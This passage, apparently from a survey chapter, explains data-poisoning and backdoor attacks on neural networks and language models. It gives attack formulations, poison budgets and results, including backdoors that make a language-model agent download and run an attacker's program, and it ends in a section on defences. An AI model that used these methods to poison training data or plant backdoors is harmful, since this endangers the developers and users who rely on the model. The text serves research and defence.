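Poisoning changes a network's weights only indirectly, through training. An attacker with access to the finished network could overwrite the weights directly, which does far more damage for the same amount of change. In the 2022 experiments, poison changed the weights of the three-layer network by 55% of their original size and lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points, while overwriting them with a change of 50% lowered it by 20 points. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) investigated whether better poison could have produced such harmful weights, or whether no poison could, in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*.

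They studied model-targeted attacks, in which the attacker first picks a harmful set of weights and then looks for poison that makes training produce it. Let $g_D(w)$ be the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at the target weights $w$, $g_P(w)$ the average gradient on the poison, and $\varepsilon$ the number of poisoned points per clean point. The target is reachable if some poison satisfies

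$$g_D(w) + \varepsilon\, g_P(w) = 0$$

The two gradients then cancel, so gradient descent stays at these weights if it reaches them. The condition doesn't guarantee that training from random weights will reach them.

For least squares, an attacker can reach every target with any amount of poison, provided that nothing limits the values of the poisoned points. In the one-weight example, a poisoned point at $(1,-11)$ changes the slope from 1 to −1. With 1,000 copies of each clean point, a single poisoned point at $(1,-10001)$ does the same.

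Logistic regression behaves differently. Write the label as +1 or −1 and let $t$ be the label times $w^\top x$, so that $t$ is positive when the model classifies the point correctly. The point's contribution to the gradient, measured along $w$, is $-t/(1+e^t)$. For a misclassified point this is positive and can grow without limit. For a correctly classified point it is negative, but never below about −0.278. If the target weights misclassify most of the clean data, the clean points contribute a large positive amount, and each poisoned point can cancel at most 0.278 of it. The attacker therefore needs at least

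$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \frac{w^\top g_D(w)}{0.278}$$

poisoned points per clean point. Below this threshold, no poison of any kind can produce the target.

The choice of target matters a lot. For example, suppose every clean point has $x=2$ and label +1, and the model has one weight. Any negative weight then misclassifies all the clean data.

| Target weight | Poisons needed per clean point | Poisoning fraction | Position of the poison, labelled +1 |
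|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.3 | 86% | −1.28 |
| −0.1 | 0.39 | 28% | −12.8 |
| −0.01 | 0.036 | 3.5% | −128 |

All three targets have zero accuracy on the clean data, but the one with the smallest weight needs far less poison. This smaller amount is enough only if the attacker places the poison 64 times as far from zero as any clean point. A defender could prevent this by limiting the range of the features.

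The theory gives a weaker result for neural networks. Applying the same argument to the last layer gives a threshold that is necessary but not sufficient, because the poison must also cancel the gradients of the earlier layers. The strict threshold is lower with more than two classes, and for ten classes it is about a quarter of the two-class value. Lu and colleagues nevertheless found that the two-class formula predicted their results better, and they used it throughout.

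Lu and colleagues searched for suitable poison with an attack called Gradient Canceling. It starts with a random sample of the training images and adjusts their pixels, but not their labels, until the gradients on clean and poisoned data come as close as possible to cancelling at the target weights. The search requires no retraining. They took their target weights from the overwriting attack, then trained each model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18, and TinyImageNet is a larger set of photographs.

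| Model | Points lost at target weights | Threshold $\tau$ | Points lost with 3 poisons per 100 clean images | With 10 per 100 | With 100 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 20.03 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
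| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

The results for the convolutional network on MNIST fit the theory well. With 100 poisons per 100 clean images, just above the network's threshold, the attack caused nearly as much damage as the target weights. Poisoning below the threshold can also do harm, because weights that don't reach the target can still lower accuracy. With three poisons per 100 clean images, far below the threshold, the same network lost 9.55 points of accuracy.

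Logistic regression also looks much more fragile than the networks in the table, partly because Lu and colleagues gave it a target that loses 71 points of accuracy, while the networks' targets lose 20 to 25. An attack designed for a 20-point loss is unlikely to cause a much larger one.

Some of the damage depended on pixel values that no clean image contained. When the researchers clipped the poisoned MNIST images to the range of the clean ones, the accuracy losses at three poisons per 100 fell by 39% to 51%. The convolutional network still lost 5.87 points, more than five times its loss under the 2022 attack.

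### Unlearnable data

Accuracy falls much further in research on unlearnable data, where somebody alters all or most of the training set. Often the data's owner makes the changes, adding a small perturbation to every image before publishing it so that a network trained on the images will do badly on ordinary ones. The perturbation may be the same for every image in a category, in which case a network can fit the training labels by recognising the perturbation and may learn little about what the objects look like.

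When every training image is poisoned, the clean term in the 2023 theory disappears, and the gradient from the poisoned data only has to be zero at the harmful weights. An attacker who adds images to somebody else's dataset can't poison all of it. Even adding one poisoned image for every clean one gives a poisoning fraction of only 50%, and the network still learns to recognise the objects from the clean half.

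Methods that work when all the training data is poisoned can be much less effective when some of it is clean. Gradient matching, which researchers have used to make data unlearnable, chooses poison whose gradient would push the model to misclassify clean examples. When Lu and colleagues used it to add three poisoned images per 100 clean ones, ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 6.01 points. With equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, it fell by 9.80 points. Results on unlearnable data are therefore poor evidence of how much a small share of poison can lower accuracy.

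### Do networks resist small attacks?

One could argue from the 2017 and 2022 results that small indiscriminate attacks are a minor problem for neural networks. Attackers who controlled a few percent of the data lowered accuracy by only a few points. If their attacks were close to the strongest possible, the clean majority of the data must be keeping the weights near their normal values, and a real attacker, who would know less than the researchers did, should do even worse.

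The losses look small in points of accuracy but larger as a proportional increase in error. In the 2022 experiments, the convolutional network on MNIST lost 1.11 points and logistic regression lost 2.79. The network's error more than doubled, from 0.87% to 1.98%, while that of logistic regression rose by about a third, from 7.65% to 10.44%. The error of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also doubled. For a system that needs to be right nearly all the time, the proportional increase in errors may matter more than the points of accuracy lost.

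The evidence gives less support to the assumption that the attacks were near their best. In the 2022 study, when the attacker took 20 steps for each training step, the three-layer network's accuracy loss rose from 1.50 to 1.71 points, though this took about ten times as much computation as the default. A year later, with the same number of poisoned images, Gradient Canceling caused more than eight times as much damage to the convolutional network on MNIST and about two and a half times as much to ResNet-18. Lu and colleagues themselves concluded that existing attacks were "under-optimized". The convolutional network had seemed more robust than the three-layer one in 2022, but it lost more accuracy under the new attack.

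In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues supplied further evidence with a better way to differentiate through training. Their algorithm saves the network's state at a few points and reruns training between them to recover the rest, without undoing any updates. For 1,000 training steps, it would need roughly 20 saved states at a time and about ten extra training runs. The gradients are exact, but for ordinary training routines they were often infinite or useless, because tiny changes in the data changed the outcome erratically. The researchers therefore altered the training routine so that its outcome varied more smoothly, with little loss of accuracy, for example by widening the network and scaling down its final outputs.

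With these gradients, they altered a small share of the CIFAR-10 training images and lowered accuracy from 92% to 78%. By their measurement, the best earlier attack, from the 2023 paper, only lowered it to 91%. That is hard to reconcile with the 13.73-point drop that Lu and colleagues reported for ResNet-18. Stricter limits on pixel values might explain part of the gap, but clipping roughly halved the damage on MNIST, and a similar reduction here would still leave a drop of about 7 points. In both papers' own results, however, a small share of poison lowered a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 14 points. The smoother training routine makes the 2025 result less general, since an attacker in practice can't choose how the victim trains.

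The 2023 thresholds show that a clean majority limits the attacker. But each threshold applies to only one set of target weights, and nobody has shown that every harmful set has a high threshold. In the invented example above, the target has zero accuracy and a low threshold. The poison in that example would be easy to spot, so the protection may come as much from limits on the data as from the number of clean points.

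The best-supported reason to expect weaker attacks in practice is that an outsider would often have less to work with than these attackers did. All of them knew the training data, the model and the training procedure, and those in the 2022 and 2023 experiments added more than 1,000 coordinated images. This protection depends on the attacker's limits, so a network whose data and training code were public would lose it.

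Weak attacks remain common in evaluations. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses label flipping to represent indiscriminate poisoning, although label flipping lowered the networks' accuracy by less than half a point in the 2022 study. In the small-model experiments in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), backdoor attacks that poisoned 1% to 5% of the training data didn't change accuracy on clean inputs. On one synthetic dataset with a strong trigger, the backdoor's success rate rose from 70% to 92% as the poisoned share grew from 1% to 5%.

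## Poisoning a neural network to cause chosen errors or plant a backdoor

An attacker can cause one particular error more easily than they can lower a network's overall accuracy. Lowering overall accuracy requires outweighing thousands of clean training examples, but few of those examples affect how the network classifies any one unusual input.

Suppose a network turns every image into two features, and its last layer classifies the image as a dog if the weighted sum of the features is positive and as a fish if it is negative. Ordinary dogs have the features (1, 0) and ordinary fish have (−1, 0), so the weights (1, 0) classify them all correctly. One unusual fish has the features (−1, 1). Its score is −1, so it is also classified correctly. If the second weight rises to 2, its score becomes 1 and the network misclassifies it as a dog. No other score changes, because the second feature is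 zero for every other image.

There are many ways to make such changes to a large network. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on a network that turns each photograph into 2,048 features and learns a weight for each feature from 1,800 clean photographs of dogs and fish. Because the network has more weights than training photographs, the weights can change in at least 248 independent ways without altering the score of any clean training photograph. Scores for new photographs can still change, but the attacks lowered accuracy on them by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%.

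### Feature collision

The method that Shafahi and colleagues used, feature collision, starts with two images. The target is the image that the attacker wants the network to misclassify, say a fish. The base is an ordinary image from the class that the attacker wants the network to choose instead, say a dog. The attacker then looks for a poisoned image $p$ that solves

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \, \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

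where $f(x)$ stands for the features the network computes from image $x$, $t$ for the target, $b$ for the base, and $\beta$ for how closely the poison must resemble the base. The first term pulls the poison's features toward those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, so a human would label it a dog. The search alternates between a gradient step on the first term and a step that averages the result with the base image. Only the poison's pixels change, while the network, the target and the labels stay fixed. The attacker needs to know the network that computes the features, but not the training data.

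In the invented example, the poison would be a picture of a dog with the features (−1, 1), which the clean network would classify as a fish. Because the picture is labeled as a dog, training raises the second weight until the poison's score is positive. The target has the same features, so the network then classifies it as a dog too.

Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target and a single poisoned image that made up 0.06% of the training set. Every attempt succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class. Koh and Liang's influence functions had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Shafahi and colleagues warned that a perfect success rate isn't generally possible. Their result depended on the network having more weights than training images, which allowed it to fit every image, including the poison.

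These results came from fine-tuning only the last layer. When training can change every layer, the network can fit the poison by changing its features instead of moving the boundary between classes. Shafahi and colleagues showed this with a smaller network on CIFAR-10, using an airplane as the target and a frog as the base. Before retraining, the poisoned frog and the airplane had nearly the same features. Retraining altered the early layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of other frogs, while the boundary hardly moved. The poison therefore no longer caused the network to classify the airplane as a frog.

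To make the target and the poisoned images harder to separate, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each poisoned image and used about 50 of them, or 0.1% of the training set. This raised the success rate to up to 60%. The network started from pre-trained weights, so the experiment did not show that the attack works on a network trained from scratch.

### Gradient matching

A network trained from scratch begins with random weights, so the attacker has no fixed features in which to place the poison. *MetaPoison* (2020) returned to the bilevel problem with an approximation that covers only the next few training steps, and reported the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. Later that year, *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) used gradient matching to attack networks trained on much larger datasets.

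The attacker starts with a trained clean network and calculates the gradient $g_t$ of the loss on the target image, using the wrong label that the attacker wants. A training step against this gradient would push the network toward the error, but the mislabelled target isn't in the training set. The attacker therefore makes small changes $\delta$ to some correctly labelled training images so that their combined gradient $g_p$ points the same way:

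$$\min_{\delta} \; 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p(\delta)}{\lVert g_t \rVert \, \lVert g_p(\delta) \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If it is positive, a small training step that lowers the loss on the poison also lowers the attacker's loss on the target. The search keeps the network's weights, the labels and the target fixed, and limits how much each pixel can change so that the images still look normal.

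Unlike feature collision, this method doesn't require the poison to have the same features as the target. In the dog-and-fish example, the attacker wants to move the weights in the direction (−1, 1). An ordinary dog moves them in the direction (1, 0), which has a cosine of −0.71 with the attacker's direction and makes the unusual fish look even more like a fish. A dog with the features (1, 3) moves them in the direction (1, 3), which has a cosine of 0.45 with the attacker's direction. Training on this dog raises the fish's score and pushes it toward the wrong class, even though the dog is no closer to the fish than an ordinary dog is.

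The gradients match only at the weights where the attacker calculated them. If the victim fine-tunes a public network, the attacker can calculate them at its actual starting weights. If the victim trains from scratch, the network will pass through different weights, and the attack works only if the gradients remain roughly aligned there. Geiping found that they stayed aligned well enough to make modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet collection misclassify chosen images, which no earlier poisoning attack had managed. The poison altered only a small fraction of the training images, and the changes were nearly invisible.

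### Backdoors with a trigger

Feature collision and gradient matching leave the target image untouched, but each attack has to be prepared for a particular image. A backdoor works on any input to which the attacker can add the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, created backdoors by adding a fixed pattern to some training images and giving them the label the attacker wanted. If $T(x)$ is image $x$ with the trigger added, $S$ the set of altered images and $a$ the attacker's label, training minimises

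$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(f_w(x), y) \; + \; \sum_{x \in S} \ell(f_w(T(x)), a)$$

where $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$ and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The trigger and the attacker's label stay fixed, and ordinary training does the rest, without a bilevel search. The two sums hardly conflict, because clean images don't contain the trigger. A network can therefore learn both the normal task and the backdoor.

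Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in networks that classified handwritten digits and then US street signs, where a sticker on a stop sign made the network read it as a speed limit sign. They assumed that the victim pays someone else to train the network, so the attacker controls the whole training process and can use as much poisoned data as necessary. An outsider who only contributes data has less freedom, but may not need much poisoned data. Shafahi and colleagues cite another backdoor attack from 2017 that used about 50 training examples.

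Fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the street-sign network for another task, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. Retraining the early layers can undo a feature-collision attack by separating the poison from its target. A backdoor can survive because the early layers may still detect the trigger, and training on clean data does little to change that.

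### How far the early results carry

By 2020 several attacks had high reported success rates, but researchers had tested them on different networks and datasets, with different amounts of poison. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, compared poisoning and backdoor attacks under the same conditions. They found that success depended heavily on the details of the test, and concluded that existing methods might not work in realistic settings. They also published a standard set of tests so that later researchers could compare attacks fairly.

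Shafahi and colleagues had already found feature collision much less reliable when training could change every layer. The attacker's knowledge of the network also matters. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu (2019) surrounded the target with several poisons in feature space so that the attack could also work on networks the attacker had never examined.

These image attacks are still useful test cases. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on removing poisoned images, includes experiments with feature collision and gradient matching that use 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, or 1% of the training set. But much of the recent work on poisoning concerns large language models. These networks learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from text that developers gather largely from the public web. Anyone who publishes a web page might therefore contribute to the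 training data.

### How much poison a language model needs

Earlier experiments on language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so under this assumption the attacker would need to write more poisoned text for each new generation of models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

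They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. To separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each combination from three random starts, for a total of 72 models.

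Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger.

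One hundred poisoned documents failed at every model size. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 for all four models by the end of training, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The last column of the table scales up from the smallest model to show how many more poisoned documents an attacker would have needed if success had depended on their percentage of the training data rather than their number.

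| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed to keep the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor on Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Putting many poisoned examples in one training step made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

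Fine-tuning gave similar results with a more harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They fitted the success rate with the formula

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\,m}}$$

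where $n$ is the number of training examples and $m$ the number of poisoned ones. Under this formula, a hundredfold increase from 1,000 examples adds only three or four to the amount of poison needed for any given success rate. The researchers cautioned that other formulas could fit the same data.

One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text. Another is that clean text never contains the trigger, so it doesn't directly teach the model to ignore the trigger. Clean training still weakened the backdoors. When the researchers put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually reduced the attack's success to almost zero.

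### Limits of the 2025 study, and newer results

In the models trained from scratch, the backdoor only produced gibberish, which is easy to measure before the model becomes an assistant. Anthropic, in its own account of the study, called the behaviours low-stakes and said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not show that backdoors planted during pretraining, the initial training on general text, survive realistic post-training, in which developers turn the model into an assistant. In a simplified test, they taught the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero. This may overstate how well post-training removes backdoors, since developers don't usually know which behaviour to correct.

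Models somewhat larger than 13 billion weights can learn such triggers. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduced a family of English-French models, reported harmless language-switching backdoors at 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights. The smallest model switched languages more than 89% of the time and the two larger ones more than 98%. These rates don't show how few documents would have been enough. For fine-tuning, *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that successful attacks in many earlier studies relied on small numbers of poisoned examples, often less than 1% of the data.

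In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues ran a much harder test. They tried to plant a harmful backdoor that would survive post-training on entirely clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and turned each into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. After the trigger, the agent was supposed to download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

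With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the backdoor survived. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt contained the malicious command. One trigger, an ordinary folder path containing a company's name, worked on 92.7% of requests in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. On a single attempt, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time. Another trigger, a rare string of symbols placed in text that the agent reads, worked on only 10.5% of requests with 32 attempts. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose were much more effective than sample conversations that demonstrated it.

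All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison, so the comparison suggests that larger models were more vulnerable. It does not test whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. Hu and colleagues came closer to testing that in some smaller experiments, in which larger models also trained on more text. This table gives the success rates for the rare string after post-training, again with 32 attempts per request.

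| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion weights, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion weights, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the folder-path trigger, 250 documents also failed at all three sizes. The three results for 50,000 would be about the same if the number of documents alone determined success, and would fall steadily from left to right if the share of poison did. But each result comes from a single training run, and runs varied widely. Even with about ten times as much poison, none of the three models with 1.7 billion weights in the main experiment exceeded 9.4% with this trigger.

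The failures at 250 documents show that 250 isn't a general threshold, but they don't refute the 2025 result. The behaviour was more complex than in the 2025 study, and the backdoor had to survive post-training. The documents were also shorter. The reported shares imply about 200 tokens each, compared with an average of 1,680 in the 2025 study, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text. Even 2,500 documents, with slightly more text in total than the 2025 study's 250, had almost no effect.

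Larger models are not always more vulnerable after post-training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used invented comments to make models favour one company over a competitor, without any trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the poison's original effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. A general preference may be easier to overwrite than a response to a trigger absent from the fine-tuning data, though the two studies also differed in their models and training methods.

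### Count and fraction as measures of budget

The poisoning fraction is still a sensible measure for indiscriminate attacks, in which clean examples directly oppose the poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how a language model's perplexity on clean text rises with the poisoned share $\varepsilon$. They found that the relative increase followed a power law,

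$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

with values of $C$ and $a$ that depended on the size of the model and how long it had trained. For a smooth loss at its minimum, theory predicts that $a$ should be 2. A little poison moves the weights in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and because the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, the loss rises only with the square of that movement. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but influential examples in the data could explain this, but present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

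For backdoors, the fraction of training data that is poisoned can be misleading. The 250 documents that succeeded in the 13-billion-weight model were a far smaller share of its data than the 100 that failed in the smallest model, which made up about 0.0014%. The 2025 results suggest that collecting more text gives attackers more places to insert the same amount of poison. A developer who relied on the fraction might instead conclude that adding clean text makes a model safer.

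The number of poisoned examples doesn't show how much each one contributes to training. Shafahi and colleagues used only one poisoned image, but the network trained on it 100 times, once in each pass through the training set. The number needed also depends on the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its initial value. Longer documents can also increase the amount of poisoned text without increasing the count. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

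Neither measure accounts for the work of getting the poison into the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated this for comments posted on web pages, and found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted in simulations, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to select training text. Multiplying the three gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt on a random page succeeds. An attacker who needed 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, or roughly 6,300 if they chose only pages that accept comments.

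## Defences tried for neural networks

Researchers have tried four main ways to protect a network from poisoned data. Sanitisation removes suspicious points before or during training. Robust training keeps the points but limits how far each one can move the weights. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given output. Repair tries to undo the damage in a network that has already learnt from poisoned data.

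The choice of defence depends partly on who controls the training. Cinà and colleagues point out that a customer who pays another company to train the network can't use robust training, and that anyone who doesn't control the data can't sanitise it. Both can still repair the network.

### Filters based on distance and loss

Most filters rely on the idea that poison must differ from clean data to change the model much. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five of them. Each filter scores every training point and discards those with the highest scores, which in these experiments made up 5% of each class.

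| Filter | Score | Assumption about poisoned points |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Distance from the average of all points with the same label | They lie far from their class |
| Slab | The same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages | They lie far away in the direction that separates the classes |
| Loss | Loss under a model trained on all the data | The model fits them badly even after training on them |
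| SVD | Distance from a flat subspace that captures most of the variation in the data | They combine features in unusual ways |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-nearest point | They are isolated |

The defender has to calculate the averages, the model and the subspace from data that already includes the poison, so an attacker can influence the filter too. The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to fool. If an attacker places six identical poisoned points far from all the clean data, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so its score is zero and the filter keeps it.

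Koh and colleagues built three attacks that exploit this weakness. They proved that the strongest attack on a two-class support vector machine needs only two distinct poisoned points, one with each label, repeated as often as the budget allows. A few repeated points barely affect the L2 and slab filters, so to get past them the attacks considered only positions that those filters would accept.

Two of the attacks also used decoy weights to get past the loss filter. The attacker first finds weights that do badly on the test data, then looks for poisoned points that those weights fit well. If training on the poison moves the model close to the decoy weights, the poisoned points have a low loss. An older attack without this step raised a spam classifier's error only to 10%, because the loss filter removed much of its poison.

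With three poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, the strongest attack raised the spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and the film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, even against whichever of the five defensive filters worked best. The fastest attack took 27 seconds to raise the spam classifier's error to 17%, compared with 286 minutes for the one that followed the gradient of the test loss. Koh and colleagues also tested existing attacks that were not designed with these filters in mind, and none got past them.

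### How far the result extends

All the models attacked in these experiments were linear classifiers, so the results aren't direct evidence about neural networks. The results also varied with the dataset. The one attack that Koh and colleagues tried on the handwritten digits 1 and 7 hardly changed the error. This agreed with an earlier proof by Steinhardt and colleagues that the L2 and slab filters limit the damage on that dataset when there is little poison.

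The attacker also knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. When Koh and colleagues changed the defender's loss function or training algorithm without telling the attacker, the attack still did most of its damage, but the loss filter became more effective.

Some of the filters were still useful against these attacks. Without the L2 filter, an attacker could place a point arbitrarily far away and change the model as much as they liked. Without the slab filter, the attack on the two digits raised the error to 4%. The SVD and nearest-neighbour filters made almost no difference.

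There is some reason to expect the same approach to work against networks. Gradient Canceling, which Lu and colleagues used in 2023 to lower the accuracy of image networks, refines one of the three attacks. Feature collision is also a problem for filters that measure distance in pixels, because its poisoned images look almost the same as clean ones. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) concludes that attackers can easily defeat filters that assume poison lies far from clean data.

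### Spectral signatures

A trigger of a few pixels barely changes an image, but it can greatly change the features that a poisoned network computes from it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this difference to find backdoor poison:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the features that one of the later layers computes from every training image with that label.
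3. Subtract the average of these features from each image's features.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them.
5. Score each image by the square of its position along that direction, and remove the images with the highest scores.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

For example, suppose a class contains 90 clean images and 10 poisoned ones. In each group, the features have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the group averages are 10 units apart. Along the line between the averages, the variance of the whole class is $1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 10^2 = 10$, while in every other direction it's 1. The method therefore picks this line. The clean images have an average score of 2 and the poisoned ones 82, so the two groups are easy to separate.

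The method depends on the distance between the groups. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ be the average features of the clean and poisoned images, $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and $q$ the poisoned share of the class. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate nearly all the poison from the clean images if

$$\lVert \mu_c - \mu_p \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{q}$$

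This guarantee requires the averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart when 5% of a class is poisoned, and about 24 when 1% is poisoned. The filter may still work at smaller distances.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger to one class. In their main results, the trigger worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images before filtering. After filtering and retraining, it caused the chosen error about as often as in a network trained without poisoned images. In one test, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but the trigger's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

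The defender has to guess the maximum number of poisoned images, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a guess of 250, it would remove 3,750 images from the ten classes, at least 3,500 of them clean. In the experiments, these removals had little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 92% and 93%. They could matter more if some classes were small or contained rare but important examples.

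### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also examined a network's internal features in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. A poisoned network may classify both an ordinary speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as speed limits, but for different reasons. Chen and colleagues assumed that the two kinds of image would therefore form separate groups in the last hidden layer.

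Their method trains a network on all the data and records the outputs of that layer for every training example. It then takes the examples of each class separately, compresses the outputs to ten numbers per example, and uses k-means to divide them into two clusters. K-means always produces two clusters, even when the class is clean, so the defender still needs to decide whether either one contains poison. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

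- **Relative size.** Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, with 70% to 30% the most uneven case. A much smaller cluster suggests poison.
- **Separation.** The silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored no higher than some clean ones.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. If the network mostly assigns them to a different class from their labels, they are probably poisoned.

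Reclassification gave the right answer every time, but it requires another training run. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clustering step sorted 99.97% of the MNIST examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels instead. They also reported perfect results on traffic signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up word at the end of a review.

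These tests used a lot of poison, usually 10% to 33% of the class under attack. On the traffic signs, the researchers couldn't plant a backdoor with 10% or less. The results therefore don't show how well the method would find a few dozen poisoned images among thousands.

### Poison that looks normal inside the network

Both methods fail if the network's features don't separate the poison from the clean data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against poisoned images that had plausible labels and no visible trigger. The researchers specified the class to search, which contained 100 poisoned images, and set the filter to remove 135 images from it. The filter found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes and almost half of them in the best case.

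Subtle triggers can also make poison hard to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the features of poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. But Tran and colleagues removed most or all of the poison in tests that included single-pixel triggers. The result may depend on the network, the layer and the amount of poison.

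Feature collision needs a different filter, because the attacker gives the poisoned image the same features as an image from another class. The deep nearest-neighbour defence compares each training image's label with those of the images closest to it in feature space. In the earlier example, the poisoned dog has the features of a fish, so the filter removes it if most of its neighbours are fish. This works less well if the attacker adds enough poisoned dogs to outnumber the fish nearby.

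### Limiting the influence of each example

Sanitisation has to identify the poison, but robust training can limit its effect without identifying it. Gradient clipping is one way to do this. In ordinary training, an example with a very large gradient can move the weights a long way in one step. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit $C$ and leaves its direction unchanged. Adding random noise then helps hide whether any particular example took part:

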